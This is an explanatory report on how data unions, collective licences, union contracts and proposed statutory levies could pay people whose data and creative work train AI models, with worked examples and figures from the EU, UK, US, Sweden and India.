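Swash is a browser plug-in that collects data about the websites people visit, sells it and gives them part of the proceeds. It uses a framework called the Data Union DAO, in which an administrator finds buyers and takes a fee. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is an online body whose members vote using digital tokens. The framework's developers also hoped to attract electric-car drivers and bank customers who wanted to sell their financial data.

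Token voting is a doubtful way to run a union. If votes depend on how many tokens people hold, as in some DAOs, a few rich holders can outvote thousands of ordinary users. Duncan also doubts that many people would take part in constant votes about data, since they already face too many decisions about consent.

People who want users to be paid for their data often point to how much advertisers spend. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, estimates that online advertising spending is about £1,000 a year per UK household, and suggests that data unions could pass some of this on to their members. But advertisers pay for people's attention as well as their data, and platforms have costs to cover. A platform can also predict much of what one household will do from the behaviour of others, as in the models of Acemoglu and colleagues. Unless most households joined, a union could expect only a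 small part of the £1,000.

Some data unions have wanted to bargain the way labour unions do. The Dutch Datavakbond hoped to negotiate with Facebook and Google over the data of people in the EU. By 2023, it had a privacy toolkit for its members and was lobbying for policy changes. Duncan called the model "largely unrealised" because platforms did not recognise such groups as representing anybody.

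### Collectives aimed at AI

In 2024, the start-up Vana invited Reddit users to exercise their right to copies of their data and pool them in a collective that could license the data to AI developers for training. About 140,000 people joined. Reddit accused Vana of exploiting a data export system that Reddit had built to comply with privacy laws, and banned the collective's forum.

Even without Reddit's opposition, the collective would have had little to bargain with. Reddit was already licensing the same posts, along with everyone else's. A developer could get all of them from Reddit, so it had no need to buy a small part from the collective.

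The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst started with data that nobody else had. For *The Call*, an exhibition that opened at the Serpentine gallery in London in 2024, they recorded 15 choirs from around the UK and trained AI models on the recordings. They also worked on a data trust that would let the singers decide how others could use the recordings. This is close to what RadicalxChange recommends for data that developers have not yet copied. But the choirs had a gallery and two well-known artists to organise them, and a developer that only wants to train a model to generate singing can find a lot of other choral music.

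The First International Data Union was founded in response to chatbots that remember past conversations, after OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory in 2025. It aims to keep such data under its members' control and manage it according to their values. Nesta presents it as an early sign that data unions could shape the AI market while that market is still young, but so far it is better evidence that people want such a union than that one can work.

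Timing might matter a great deal. Nesta worries that the most popular chatbot could use its conversations to improve the next model, attract more users, and eventually dominate the market. A union that started early might keep some of those conversations out of any single company's control. But it would have to persuade people to move their chats, or at least copy them, when the chatbot they already use is convenient and can draw on their earlier chats.

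### The EU's rules for intermediaries

The EU tried to make data intermediaries more trustworthy by regulating them. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers commercial "data intermediation services" and non-profit "data altruism organisations", and it recognises data cooperatives. Intermediation services must notify the authorities, stay neutral between the suppliers and users of data, and operate through a separate legal entity. Those that act for individuals must also put those individuals' interests first.

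Before the law, EU officials predicted that 100 to 150 providers would register, but only 27 had done so by November 2025. Some governments were slow to appoint the authorities that handle registrations. In May 2024, the European Commission started proceedings against 18 member states over this, and six still had not complied by late 2025.

Providers also said that the rules made it hard to make money. To keep intermediaries neutral, the rules limited how they could enrich data and analyse it across sectors, which ruled out services that customers might have paid for. One medium-sized company estimated that splitting off its intermediary business would cost more than €1 million in overheads. Looser rules might still not have attracted many data unions, because the Act lets an intermediary negotiate but does not oblige a developer to respond.

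In November 2025, the Commission proposed loosening the regime as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to several digital laws. Registration would become voluntary, and providers would no longer need a separate legal entity. Only registered providers could use the official EU label, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The digital rights network EDRi objects in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis* that the label could come to mean very little if registration is optional and carries weaker obligations.

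The Commission's supporting figures suggest that the change would bring in 21 to 36 more providers, but that estimate starts from 150 existing ones. Applying the same percentages to the 27 that had actually registered gives four to six more.

These changes were not yet law in late October 2026. Some reports that "the Digital Omnibus" passed that summer refer to a separate law on AI. The proposal on data, which would also fold the Data Governance Act into the Data Act, was moving much more slowly (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A draft report from two European Parliament committees added its own rules on intermediaries (MLex, *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report*, 2026). On 21 October, the member states' governments agreed their position in the Council of the EU, which was then ready to negotiate the final text with Parliament (Council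 of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

Other parts of the same package could matter more to a data union than the rules on registration. Rijo explains that the Commission's text would confirm that companies can rely on "legitimate interest" to develop AI using personal data, which would make union members' consent worth less. The text would also let companies refuse or charge for access requests that they can show are abusive. Uber and Ola used a similar argument against Worker Info Exchange and lost, but a clearer rule might give companies another chance to resist drivers' joint requests.

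Some advocates want the EU to go much further. *EU Data Union Strategy* (Henderson and Lakoubay, 2025), a submission for RadicalxChange, proposes that representatives of a whole sector negotiate prices and terms, and that AI companies be barred from bypassing them by buying from individuals. (The "Union" in the strategy's name is the European Union.) This rule would prevent the separate deals that weakened the illustrators in Dai and colleagues' example. It would also restrict illustrators who want to make their own deals, and competition authorities would have good reason to examine the prices.

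They also recommend software that lets a union control and charge for each use of its data, so it doesn't have to sell a whole archive at once. This could help with information that developers need repeatedly, such as a frequently updated medical database. It would help less with a set of daisy drawings, because a developer may need to train on them only once.

### Why they stay small

A data intermediary in the EU has fixed costs of perhaps €250,000 a year for staff, computers and an office. Before it can pay out anything, it has to earn €50 a year per member if it has 5,000 members, but only 25 cents if it has a million. Dropping the requirement for a separate legal entity might save about a sixth of these costs, which would help much less than having more members.

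Reddit's licences give a rough idea of what a member's data might earn. If Reddit had divided its $203 million equally among the roughly 73 million people who used the site each day at the end of 2023, each would have received less than $3. A few prolific contributors might deserve much more. A union that could earn €3 a year from each member's data would need more than 80,000 members to cover its fixed costs before it could pay them anything.

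Nesta calls the difficulty of getting started the "cold start" problem, and compares it to asking British drivers to switch to the right-hand side of the road one at a time. A union with a hundred members has no power, so the next person has little reason to join. Driver's Seat partly avoided this with an app that was useful to its first user. A union of chatbot users could similarly offer a good way to search old conversations or move them between services.

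Useful tools can attract members without giving them much power over a company. A union of 5,000 drivers could help its members choose better shifts, but Uber could easily replace them if they all left. The union's data might still have been worth something to a city that wanted to know how long drivers waited between trips, because the city had few other ways to find out. Researchers and local governments were the buyers who most needed these groups' data, while the largest platforms already had it or could get enough from other people.

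Keeping members involved is another problem. Nesta warns that a union that can't engage enough of its members may lose its legitimacy and drift from what they want. A member with €3 a year at stake has little reason to read about licensing terms. At MIDATA, people can leave much of the work to an elected ethics board and still decide about their own records. That seems more realistic than asking everyone to vote on every sale, though the board still needs oversight.

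Driver's Seat had more than 5,000 users at the end of 2022, but the Platform Co-op Directory lists it with 10 members. The directory also lists 10 workers, so the membership figure may refer to staff rather than drivers who had joined. If the cooperative did have only 10 members, very few users ever became owners. A union in that position could claim to hold thousands of people's data, but it would have a much weaker claim to represent those people when dealing with a developer.

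## What have collective licences and union contracts obtained?

Unlike most data unions, copyright societies and labour unions already have thousands of members and a regular income. Even so, no frontier developer appears to have signed a general collective licence by early December 2026. The largest known payment to a broad group of authors came from a lawsuit over pirated books. The best-known union contracts on AI restrict how employers use it, and very few require payment when members' work is used to train AI.

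### How a collective licence works

The Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells British schools, companies and public bodies licences to copy extracts from books and magazines. Its system has five steps, and most collective licences follow similar ones.

1. Rightholders give a mandate, which is permission for a body to license their work. CLA works as an agent for three societies that obtain these rights from authors, publishers and artists, according to CLA.
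2. The works under mandate form the repertoire. A large repertoire is easier to sell because it saves the buyer more separate negotiations.
3. The body sets or negotiates a tariff, such as a fee per employee or a share of the buyer's revenue. Under a blanket licence, one fee covers the whole repertoire.
4. Licensees report what they have used, or the body estimates it from a sample.
5. The body deducts its costs and distributes the rest.

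Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS), the society that represents publishers within CLA, handles the last two steps fairly cheaply. *Collective rights management in the publishing sector* (Faulder, 2019) describes how PLS worked out payments from surveys, record-keeping and samples, and kept 6 per cent for administration. In 2018–19 that left £38.3 million for just over 4,000 publishers, so the average publisher received about £9,600 and was charged about £600. The charges came to about £2.4 million in total. CLA also has its own costs to cover. By 2025–26, PLS was distributing more than £49.3 million (ALPSP's *Publishers' Licensing Services*). PLS built up this income from photocopying and scanning, and a new data union would need years to reach a similar level.

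AI training makes the fourth step much harder. A school can record which chapter it copied, but a developer copies everything at the start, and nobody can reliably measure how much each work contributes to a model's later answers. A society could instead pay by the word or title, which would be cheap to run but would reward people for submitting a lot of text, whether or not it was useful.

### Paying for training and paying for answers

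Many recent licences avoid this difficulty because they cover retrieval and display instead of training, and a computer can log each retrieval or display. Retrieval means searching for documents when a user asks a question and giving them to the model, and display means showing some of the text to the user. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) draws on a list of deals kept by Rob Kelly, who finds that training is disappearing from the deals.

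Retrieval also changes the bargaining position, because a newspaper can still withhold future articles that an AI system would look up to answer questions. It gives the botanical illustrator little bargaining power, though, since an image model can draw a daisy without looking up any of her pictures.

Employers also buy licences that let their staff put articles into AI tools. CLA has included this in new and renewed workplace licences since May 2025, with limits on what staff may do with the results (Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025)). The American Copyright Clearance Center added similar rights to its annual licence in mid-2024, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026). A drug company, for example, might pay for its chemists to summarise journal articles, while the developer of the model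 they use pays nothing.

Small publishers seem to earn more from this corporate market than from chatbots. Digiday's *AI royalties for small and midsize publishers* reports that their new royalties come from retrieval systems inside companies, such as those using the licensed archive of Factiva, Dow Jones's business news service.

The main collective schemes are:

| Scheme | What it covers | Known licensees |
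|---|---|---|
| CLA generative AI licence, UK | Training, fine-tuning and retrieval; text only | None announced |
| STIM licence, Sweden | Training of music models, and the songs they generate | Songfox, a start-up |
| CLA and Copyright Clearance Center workplace licences | Use of AI by an organisation's own staff | Companies and public bodies |
| News/Media Alliance agreement, United States | Use in AI answers | Bria, a start-up |
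| Internet Licensing Collective, United States | Use in AI answers | Yahoo, for its search tool Scout |

### Britain's training licence

The British licence is one of the few that would pay writers and publishers for training. CLA planned to launch it in the third quarter of 2025, but publishers could not opt in until March 2026. Tobitt (2026), in *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*, reports that CLA had built a store of content for developers to use and had begun early discussions with AI companies. After an industry conference that autumn, PLS still described collective licensing as "a possible route" in *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026).

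The content store is probably the scheme's best feature. British copyright law gives publishers little power over a developer that trains abroad, so permission alone may not be worth much. A clean, well-labelled archive from hundreds of specialist publishers could save a developer work wherever it trains. Tom West, the chief executive of PLS, also expects developers to pay because websites are blocking more crawlers, lawsuits are multiplying, and the web will fill with poor material unless someone pays for better material.

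West's last reason is the weakest. If one developer pays to keep a medical magazine in business, competing developers also benefit, since they can often read the same magazine or learn the same facts elsewhere. Each developer would therefore prefer somebody else to pay. Brookings similarly argues that publishers have more power than they realise because AI depends on a steady supply of good human work. That may be true of publishers as a whole, but it gives a developer little reason to pay any particular one.

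The scheme also leaves people out. CLA told the UK Parliament that the training licence would cover only text, so the botanical illustrator could not license her drawings through it. Some magazines and newspapers license their work through another body, NLA Media Access, which has separate plans for AI. A developer that signed with CLA would therefore still need other permissions.

### Sweden and the Nordic societies

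STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and music publishers, launched a licence for AI training in September 2025. Its first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up whose users make songs with AI. Licensees pay fees and a share of revenue, and they must use software from an outside company, Sureel, that estimates which songs influenced each new one. If the software works well, it would solve the problem of usage reports for training. But current methods for tracing a model's output to its training data are unreliable, so two songwriters could reasonably dispute who influenced a chorus.

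Songfox also had an unusually strong reason to sign, because a small company that sells music can't easily survive a lawsuit from the music industry, and a licence may reassure its investors and customers. A frontier developer with billions of dollars can afford to wait for the courts to rule.

The Nordic countries have long used extended collective licences, which also cover rightholders who never joined the collecting society that grants them. These licences should suit AI training, because developers want all the works they can get and cannot find every author.

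But some of these licences may charge for uses that are already free, since EU law probably permits training on accessible works whose owners have not opted out. An illustrator who has never heard of her national society has probably not opted out. In *Licensing works for AI*, Still (2026) asks whether Nordic societies comply with the EU's rules on collective management, which require good-faith negotiation and reasonable tariffs, when they extend their licences to uses already covered by a copyright exception. She thinks developers clearly need permission to include protected works in a model's output, but that the exact scope of the exception for training remains uncertain.

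That uncertainty is a partial defence of the societies, because a company may sensibly pay for a licence it might not need, much as it pays for insurance. But the price should reflect the risk, so a society that charged as if every use needed permission would be overcharging. If the EU's Court of Justice confirms that the exception covers training, the societies could still charge for works whose owners have opted out. An extended licence would then be least useful to the non-members it was designed to include.

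### The licence that Yahoo joined

In September 2025, a group of publishers and technology companies launched Really Simple Licensing (RSL), a standard that lets websites state their terms for AI crawlers, including any charges, in machine-readable form. They also set up the non-profit RSL Collective to negotiate for its members. The standard cannot make developers pay, and Digiday reported that AI companies were still not complying with it two months later.

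The RSL Collective is becoming the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) (Guaglione (2026), in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of ‘Spotify-like’ collective AI content licensing model*). On 12 November 2026 it announced its first licensee, Yahoo, whose search tool Scout uses AI to answer questions. The collective says it represents more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms (Schwartz (2026), in *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage*).

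Yahoo pays a blanket fee linked to revenue, but neither side has disclosed the amount. Doug Leeds, one of the collective's founders, says fees will grow as a licensee's business grows, which lets new companies start cheaply. This partly answers the objection that collective pricing shuts out small developers.

The collective then divides the money according to how Scout uses each publisher's work. A publisher may earn less when the AI only checks a fact against its article than when the AI displays detailed election results and credits the source, according to an example quoted in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* (Deck, 2026).

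Suppose a licensee pays $800,000 and the collective keeps $100,000 for its costs. The collective gives one point for each fact checked and four for each passage displayed with credit.

| | Uses in the year | Points | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | 100,000 passages displayed with credit | 400,000 | $400,000 |
| Medical journal | 300,000 facts checked | 300,000 | $300,000 |
| Recipe forum | None, though the model learned from its old posts | 0 | $0 |

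These rules are much easier to apply than Shapley values, but they reward visibility. The journal earns less than the newspaper even if the journal's facts prevent serious errors, and the forum earns nothing for helping to train the model. If Scout retrieved the forum's pages, the money would go to the forum's owner. Reddit was one of the first supporters of the standard, and its volunteers might gain no more from a collective licence than they did from Reddit's earlier deals.

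Yahoo's decision to sign is only modest evidence that the approach can win over reluctant buyers. The RSL Collective's *New RSL Web Standard and Collective Rights Organization Automate Content Licensing* (2025) lists Yahoo among the standard's first supporters. Yahoo is a publisher as well as a search company, and it doesn't train a frontier model. Its Scout tool ran on Anthropic's Claude when it launched in January 2026. The licence pays publishers for articles that Scout looks up, but not for what Claude had already learned from them.

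Membership is non-exclusive, so a large publisher can belong to the collective and still sell to developers directly. That makes joining easy but weakens any threat by the collective to withhold content, because a developer can bypass it.

Guaglione reports a much higher estimate from the consultancy Mather Economics, that collective licensing could bring publishers 15 to 35 per cent of AI companies' revenue. The estimate uses OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue and an economic model that includes scaling laws for training data. But a scaling law can at best estimate what a large body of data contributes. A collective can charge only for what developers can't get elsewhere, and only if they need its permission or its files. PLS cites $3.2 billion for all known AI data licensing revenue since 2023, most of which did not come through collectives.

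The News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, offers its members a simpler arrangement through an agreement with Bria. Members who join earn money according to how often their work contributes to AI answers, Digiday reports. One standard contract saves both sides hundreds of meetings, which helps a local newspaper without a legal department even if the price is no higher than it could have obtained alone.

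### What large publishers get on their own

Frontier developers pay for content mostly through separate deals with large publishers. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay News Corp, the owner of *The Wall Street Journal*, up to $50 million a year. It also cites reports that OpenAI's deals with India's two largest newspaper groups could be worth about $5 million and $3 million a year.

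The developers have taken different approaches:

| Developer | How it has dealt with publishers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usually one large publisher per country; also settled a lawsuit with Brazil's *Folha* by signing a deal |
| Google | Several deals, including the Associated Press, CNN and Reach, and a paid pilot with more than 400 publications |
| Meta | Deals with selected publishers, including News Corp |
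| Microsoft | A marketplace for publishers' content, and a direct deal with Australia's Nine Entertainment |
| Anthropic | A first paid news deal, with the Associated Press, in November 2026 |

Madhav Chinnappa, a former Google executive, described OpenAI's approach in an interview with the Reuters Institute, and Everything-PR reported the size of Google's pilot. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) presents the Associated Press deal as a change of course for Anthropic, which had long relied on fair use while its competitors paid.

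Direct deals let a publisher keep the whole fee, but they go mostly to the largest groups. *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page* (Rijo, 2026) contrasts these deals with payments of a tenth of a cent per page. At that rate, a site would have to serve AI crawlers 50 billion pages to earn the $50 million that News Corp might get from Meta in a year.

A large publisher's deal may also lower the price of other publishers' work. Once OpenAI has licensed the country's biggest newspaper, it needs smaller papers less because they cover much of the same national news. A local paper that sends the only reporter to a council meeting still has something unique, but chatbot users may not ask about that meeting often enough for OpenAI to pay for the coverage. A collective would have more leverage if it included the biggest newspaper, but that newspaper has the least reason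 to join.

Many of these contracts cover the use of published work in AI answers, and their public terms include little about training. OpenAI's three-year deal with Axios, for instance, lets ChatGPT use Axios's journalism to answer questions, with credit and links (Digiday). Perplexity, an AI search company, set up a $42.5 million pool that pays publishers based on how often people and AI agents use their work, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. Neither arrangement offers much to a writer whose old articles were used only to train a model.

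### The $1.5 billion settlement

Anthropic's settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* was much larger, but it was compensation for piracy, not a licence. The company agreed to pay about $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The list of eligible books had 482,460 titles, so the gross amount is about $3,100 per title.

A federal judge gave final approval to the settlement with Anthropic on 20 July 2026. In September, class counsel told authors and publishers to expect the first payments by 15 November (*Status Report*, 2026). After fees and expenses, the money then in the fund came to about $2,204 per book. Anthropic still had to contribute a final $450 million plus interest, which would add up to about $1,020 for each book claimed, before interest and any further deductions. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, according to Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic*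 (2026).

An author doesn't necessarily receive the whole amount. The Authors Guild reports that each book's copyright owners divide it according to their publishing contract or, for books outside education, a default split they have chosen. An author who shared the first payment equally with her publisher would get about $1,100.

The settlement released Anthropic from claims over its past copying of the listed books. It did not license future training or stop authors from suing over Claude's output. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it downloaded from the pirate libraries (*$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit*), but it did not have to destroy or retrain any model.

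The amount reflects the penalties for piracy more than the value of books as training data. American copyright law normally sets damages of at least $750 per infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 482,460 books, that means at least $362 million and potentially $72 billion, so Anthropic had a strong reason to avoid a trial. By comparison, Taylor & Francis's reported deal came to about $3,300 per journal, and each journal contains many volumes of articles.

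The deal that HarperCollins offered some of its authors in 2024 may be a better guide to the price of training on a book. An AI company, reportedly Microsoft, would pay $5,000 to train on a non-fiction book for three years, and the author and publisher would each get half. Authors could refuse. Under the *Bartz* ruling, a developer could also buy a printed copy and scan it, so the price probably reflects unusual books or a wish to avoid legal risk.

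Unlike most data unions, the settlement still managed to bring together a large group, the owners of almost half a million works. It did not have to ask each owner to join first, because a class action includes everyone eligible who does not withdraw. Owners also had more reason to file a claim for a few thousand dollars than people have to vote over €3. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports claims for 91.3 per cent of the listed books, compared with, by some estimates, less than 10 per cent in a typical class action.

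The settlement also left many people out. Only books registered with the US Copyright Office in time qualified, though Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, many of them duplicates. According to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026), the most substantial objections came from people outside the class, and the court declined to consider them. The botanical illustrator whose unregistered drawings were on the open web has no comparable claim.

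### What union contracts say about training

A labour union negotiates with an employer, which usually owns the work and is seldom the company that trains the model. American studios own most of the scripts that screenwriters write for them, so the Writers Guild cannot license those scripts to a developer, but it can threaten a strike to influence what the studios do with them.

The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract prevents studios from treating AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. The guild also reserved the right to argue that using writers' material to train AI is unlawful or breaks the contract. This left the question unresolved and brought in no money.

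The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won consent and payment for digital replicas in its 2023 contract. It was negotiating again in the spring of 2026, and observers expected AI and the use of actors' likenesses to be key issues. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026) quotes the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, as saying that every contract the union had negotiated included protections on AI. He listed consent and payment for replicas, limits on their use, and notice and bargaining over "synthetics", or entirely artificial performers.

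Payment for replicas addresses only part of the problem. A replica copies one recognisable actor, who can refuse or name a price. But a model trained on thousands of performances could produce a convincing extra who resembles none of the actors in them. No actor could then claim a replica fee, although all of them might still lose work. Notifying the union and bargaining with it over synthetic performers come closer to addressing this externality, because the union can object on behalf of all the actors.

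The NewsGuild, an American journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*. At Politico, union members took management to arbitration over inaccurate AI tools it had introduced without the union's permission, and management dismantled the tools. Bloomberg Government reports that provisions won by the NewsGuild and the Writers Guild include advance notice when a company wants to license work for AI training.

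Notice gives a union time to ask for a share of the money. At *Le Monde*, unions and management agreed that journalists would receive a quarter of the revenue from the paper's deal with OpenAI. If a publisher with 500 journalists earned $5 million a year from such a deal and split a quarter of it equally among them, each would receive $2,500 a year. Revenue sharing is probably the most promising kind of union contract for people whose employer owns their work, though it pays only if the employer has a deal.

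In 2024 SAG-AFTRA also signed an agreement covering AI training, with Ethovox, a small company founded by voice actors that wanted recordings to train a general voice model. Performers were to receive a fee for each session and a share of revenue for as long as the model was in use. Ethovox had not yet built the model and needed new recordings, which the actors could withhold. A frontier developer that already has millions of hours of speech would have much less reason to accept such terms.

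### When an employer records the work

Some workers produce training data simply by doing their jobs. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied an early case in *Generative AI at Work* (2025), which covered about 5,000 customer service agents at a software company, of whom about 1,600 had an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant had learned from past conversations what distinguished the best agents. On average, agents with the assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems per hour. Less experienced agents improved the most, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell slightly.

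The assistant probably spread the best agents' methods to everyone else. This helped new agents, customers and the employer, but it also made the best agents' skill less scarce. An agent whose bonus depended on outperforming colleagues could have earned less because they had learned from her conversations through the assistant. The researchers ask whether companies should pay such workers for the data they contribute.

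A union could ask for a fee per recorded hour, a share of the savings, or a promise that the employer will not sell the recordings to a developer or use them to replace staff. The contract at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, already requires AI to support workers and not replace them. Management must also notify the union and negotiate before it introduces new AI tools. That requirement applies to tools the company introduces, so it may not cover recordings the company makes to train a model elsewhere.

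The law gives unions some help with the recording itself. The American labour board decided in 1997 that employers must bargain over hidden cameras at work, and a union could argue the same about software that records every click. German works councils, which employees elect, have a stronger right, because an employer generally needs their agreement, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, before it installs technology that can monitor staff. Councils can use this right to limit what happens to the recordings, but it does not entitle anyone to a fee.

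Workers have the most leverage before recording starts, when the employer needs them both to do the job and to demonstrate it. Afterwards, the employer can still use the recordings if the workers strike. A union might therefore do better to ask for a continuing share of the savings than for a single payment.

Even a good union contract protects only the workers it covers. Axios reports that unions represent 11.2 per cent of American workers, and only 4.4 per cent of those in computer occupations. If a unionised call centre refuses to record its agents, a developer can pay a non-union call centre to record its agents instead, and sell the resulting model to both.

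## Could a levy set by law replace bargaining?

Collective licences and union contracts apply only to the people they cover and the companies that sign them. A statutory levy would bind every developer without needing anyone's agreement. The botanical illustrator might get some money without bargaining, but under several of the proposals she would lose her right to refuse. None of them was law by early December 2026.

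### Why deals may miss most training data

The Dutch language model GPT-NL uses publishers' archives only under licence. The publishers get nothing upfront but share half of the model's licence revenue. In Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, Paul Keller of Open Future, a European think tank, objects that half the revenue of a model that can't compete is next to nothing, and that the developers who earn the most would never join such a scheme voluntarily. If GPT-NL earned €1 million in a year, its publishers would share €500,000, whereas a 1 per cent levy on €10 billion of other developers' revenue would raise €100 million.

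Keller adds that deals mostly reach large, organised rightholders. Even in GPT-NL's case, the Dutch authors' union says it is unclear whether the journalists who wrote the archived articles will receive anything. Much other training data, such as public-domain texts and government information, has no owner who could license it.

He is right about most deals so far, although extended collective licences and the *Bartz* settlement do include people who never joined. But a developer still has to agree to such a licence, and the settlement came about only because of piracy.

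### How Open Future's levy would work

On 10 November, Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) proposed a levy for the EU that would work as follows:

1. A company owes the levy if it sells access in the EU to a model trained on publicly available content. It does not matter where the company is based or where it trained the model.
2. It pays a percentage of its EU revenue from that access into a single European fund.
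3. In return, developers may train on publicly available content even if the owner has opted out.
4. Most of the fund goes to creators and rightholders through collective management organisations, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers.
5. A fixed share goes to libraries, archives, museums, open knowledge projects and public service media.

Suppose a developer earned $10 billion from model access in the EU and the levy rate was 3 per cent. It would owe $300 million. If the institutions in the last step got 30 per cent, they would receive $90 million, leaving $210 million for creators and rightholders. If the law guaranteed authors and performers half of that, they would get at least $105 million. These percentages are illustrative, and Open Future does not specify the size of the shares.

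Under a levy set by law, authors could not waive their claim to payment. This matters because many sign their exclusive rights over to a publisher, which can then keep most of a licence fee. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Limitation-Based Remuneration Rights* (2025) explains that the law can make a right to payment impossible to transfer, so the author keeps it whatever her contract says. The legal scholar Christophe Geiger also favours paying authors directly. According to Infojustice, he argues that Europe's opt-out leads back to licences that publishers and producers control and that are unlikely to benefit authors.

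Researchers would not pay the levy, nor would developers who release their models under an open-source licence, but a company that sold access to one of those models would. Content behind a paywall or another access control would stay outside the scheme, so its owners could still license it. The scheme would not cover retrieval either, so newspapers could still charge companies whose chatbots look up their articles.

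Revenue is harder to define when a company does not sell access to its model separately. A search engine might use its own model to write free summaries and earn money from the advertisements beside them. Some of that revenue comes from the model, but no invoice shows how much. Open Future has not yet settled how to measure such "deemed model access". If the levy excluded it, companies could reduce what they owed by building models into other products.

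### Other proposals in Europe and India

Open Future consulted the French AI developer Mistral, whose chief executive, Arthur Mensch, had called for a levy in March 2026. Mensch proposed in *AI companies should pay a content levy in Europe* that every commercial provider of AI models in Europe pay a share of its revenue. According to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*, the levy would shield developers from liability for training on material accessible online but would not replace licensing deals.

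Reports differ on the rate of Mistral's proposed levy. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Wants to Pay Europe for Its Content* gives 1 to 1.5 per cent, while Torregano (2026), in *Mistral Proposes a Fund for Culture*, gives 3 to 5 per cent. Tech.eu's *AI model giants should pay a levy to operate in Europe* (2026) mentions a report of 1 to 5 per cent that Mistral had not confirmed. Mensch would spend the money on new content and Europe's cultural sectors, so the fund could pay for a new film without paying an illustrator whose old drawings were used to train the model.

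India's proposal is closer to a conventional licence. In December 2025, a government committee recommended a mandatory blanket licence that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, in return for royalties set by law (LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*). Publishers could not opt out, and a non-profit body would collect royalties for both members and non-members, according to LexisNexis' *DPIIT committee on AI and copyright suggests compromise position on data mining* (2025). Developers would start paying only once their product was commercially viable (Convergence Now's *Is India About to Make AI Pay for Copyrighted Content?*).

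Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reports that the committee promised a second paper by February 2026 but had not produced it by October. The Delhi High Court's interim order in OpenAI's favour, which Thyagarajan contrasts with the committee's approach, has given developers less reason to accept royalties, because a compulsory licence offers them little beyond legal certainty while they can train for free.

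The European Parliament (2026) rejected a flat payment in exchange for a global training licence. It wants rightholders to remain free to refuse or set their own price, and it asked the European Commission to help establish voluntary collective licences in each sector and to look for a way to pay for past uses. The non-binding resolution passed by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt (2026), in *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). An earlier draft by Axel Voss, the member who led the work, included a temporary flat fee of 5 to 7 per cent of AI companies' global revenue, according to Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025).

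The European Commission has not chosen between these approaches. In its formal reply to Parliament, *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), it promises to explore measures that would make licences easier to conclude and does not mention a levy. It then ran a consultation on copyright from 29 September to 3 November (The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026)). It could propose legislation in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

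EU member states have begun to press for payment. On 20 November, Germany, France, Poland, Spain and 11 other states asked for a legislative proposal soon (Hesse (2026), in *KI und Urheberrecht*). Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026) reports that on 3 December, 13 countries asked the Commission to consider giving creators a statutory right to payment when companies use their work to develop AI.

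A German position paper from late November would let rightholders either allow unrestricted training and receive royalties through a collecting society, or opt out and negotiate alone (Mills (2026), in *EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output*). Payment would depend on AI output that competes directly with human work, but Germany has not yet defined direct competition or said how to calculate the fee.

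Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) also proposes a levy, but the money would go into a general fund for open information, and individuals would have no right to payment.

| Proposal | Can rightholders refuse training? | Who gets the money | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Future | Only by restricting access to the work | Creators, rightholders and public-interest institutions | Discussion paper |
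| Mistral | Probably not, if the work is accessible online | New content and the cultural sectors | Company proposal |
| India's committee | No | Copyright owners | Working paper; second part overdue |
| Germany | Yes, by opting out | Rightholders who allow training | Position paper |
| Creative Commons | Yes, by opting out | Open information projects | Consultation response |
| European Parliament | Yes | Rightholders who sign licences | Non-binding resolution |

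### What a levy solves

In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, a user accepts a low price for her data because other people's data have already revealed information about her. A levy removes that pressure to sell cheaply, since developers owe the same amount whether or not she agrees, and other people can't lower the rate by accepting less. It also prevents holdouts, because no rightholder can delay a deal by demanding most of its value.

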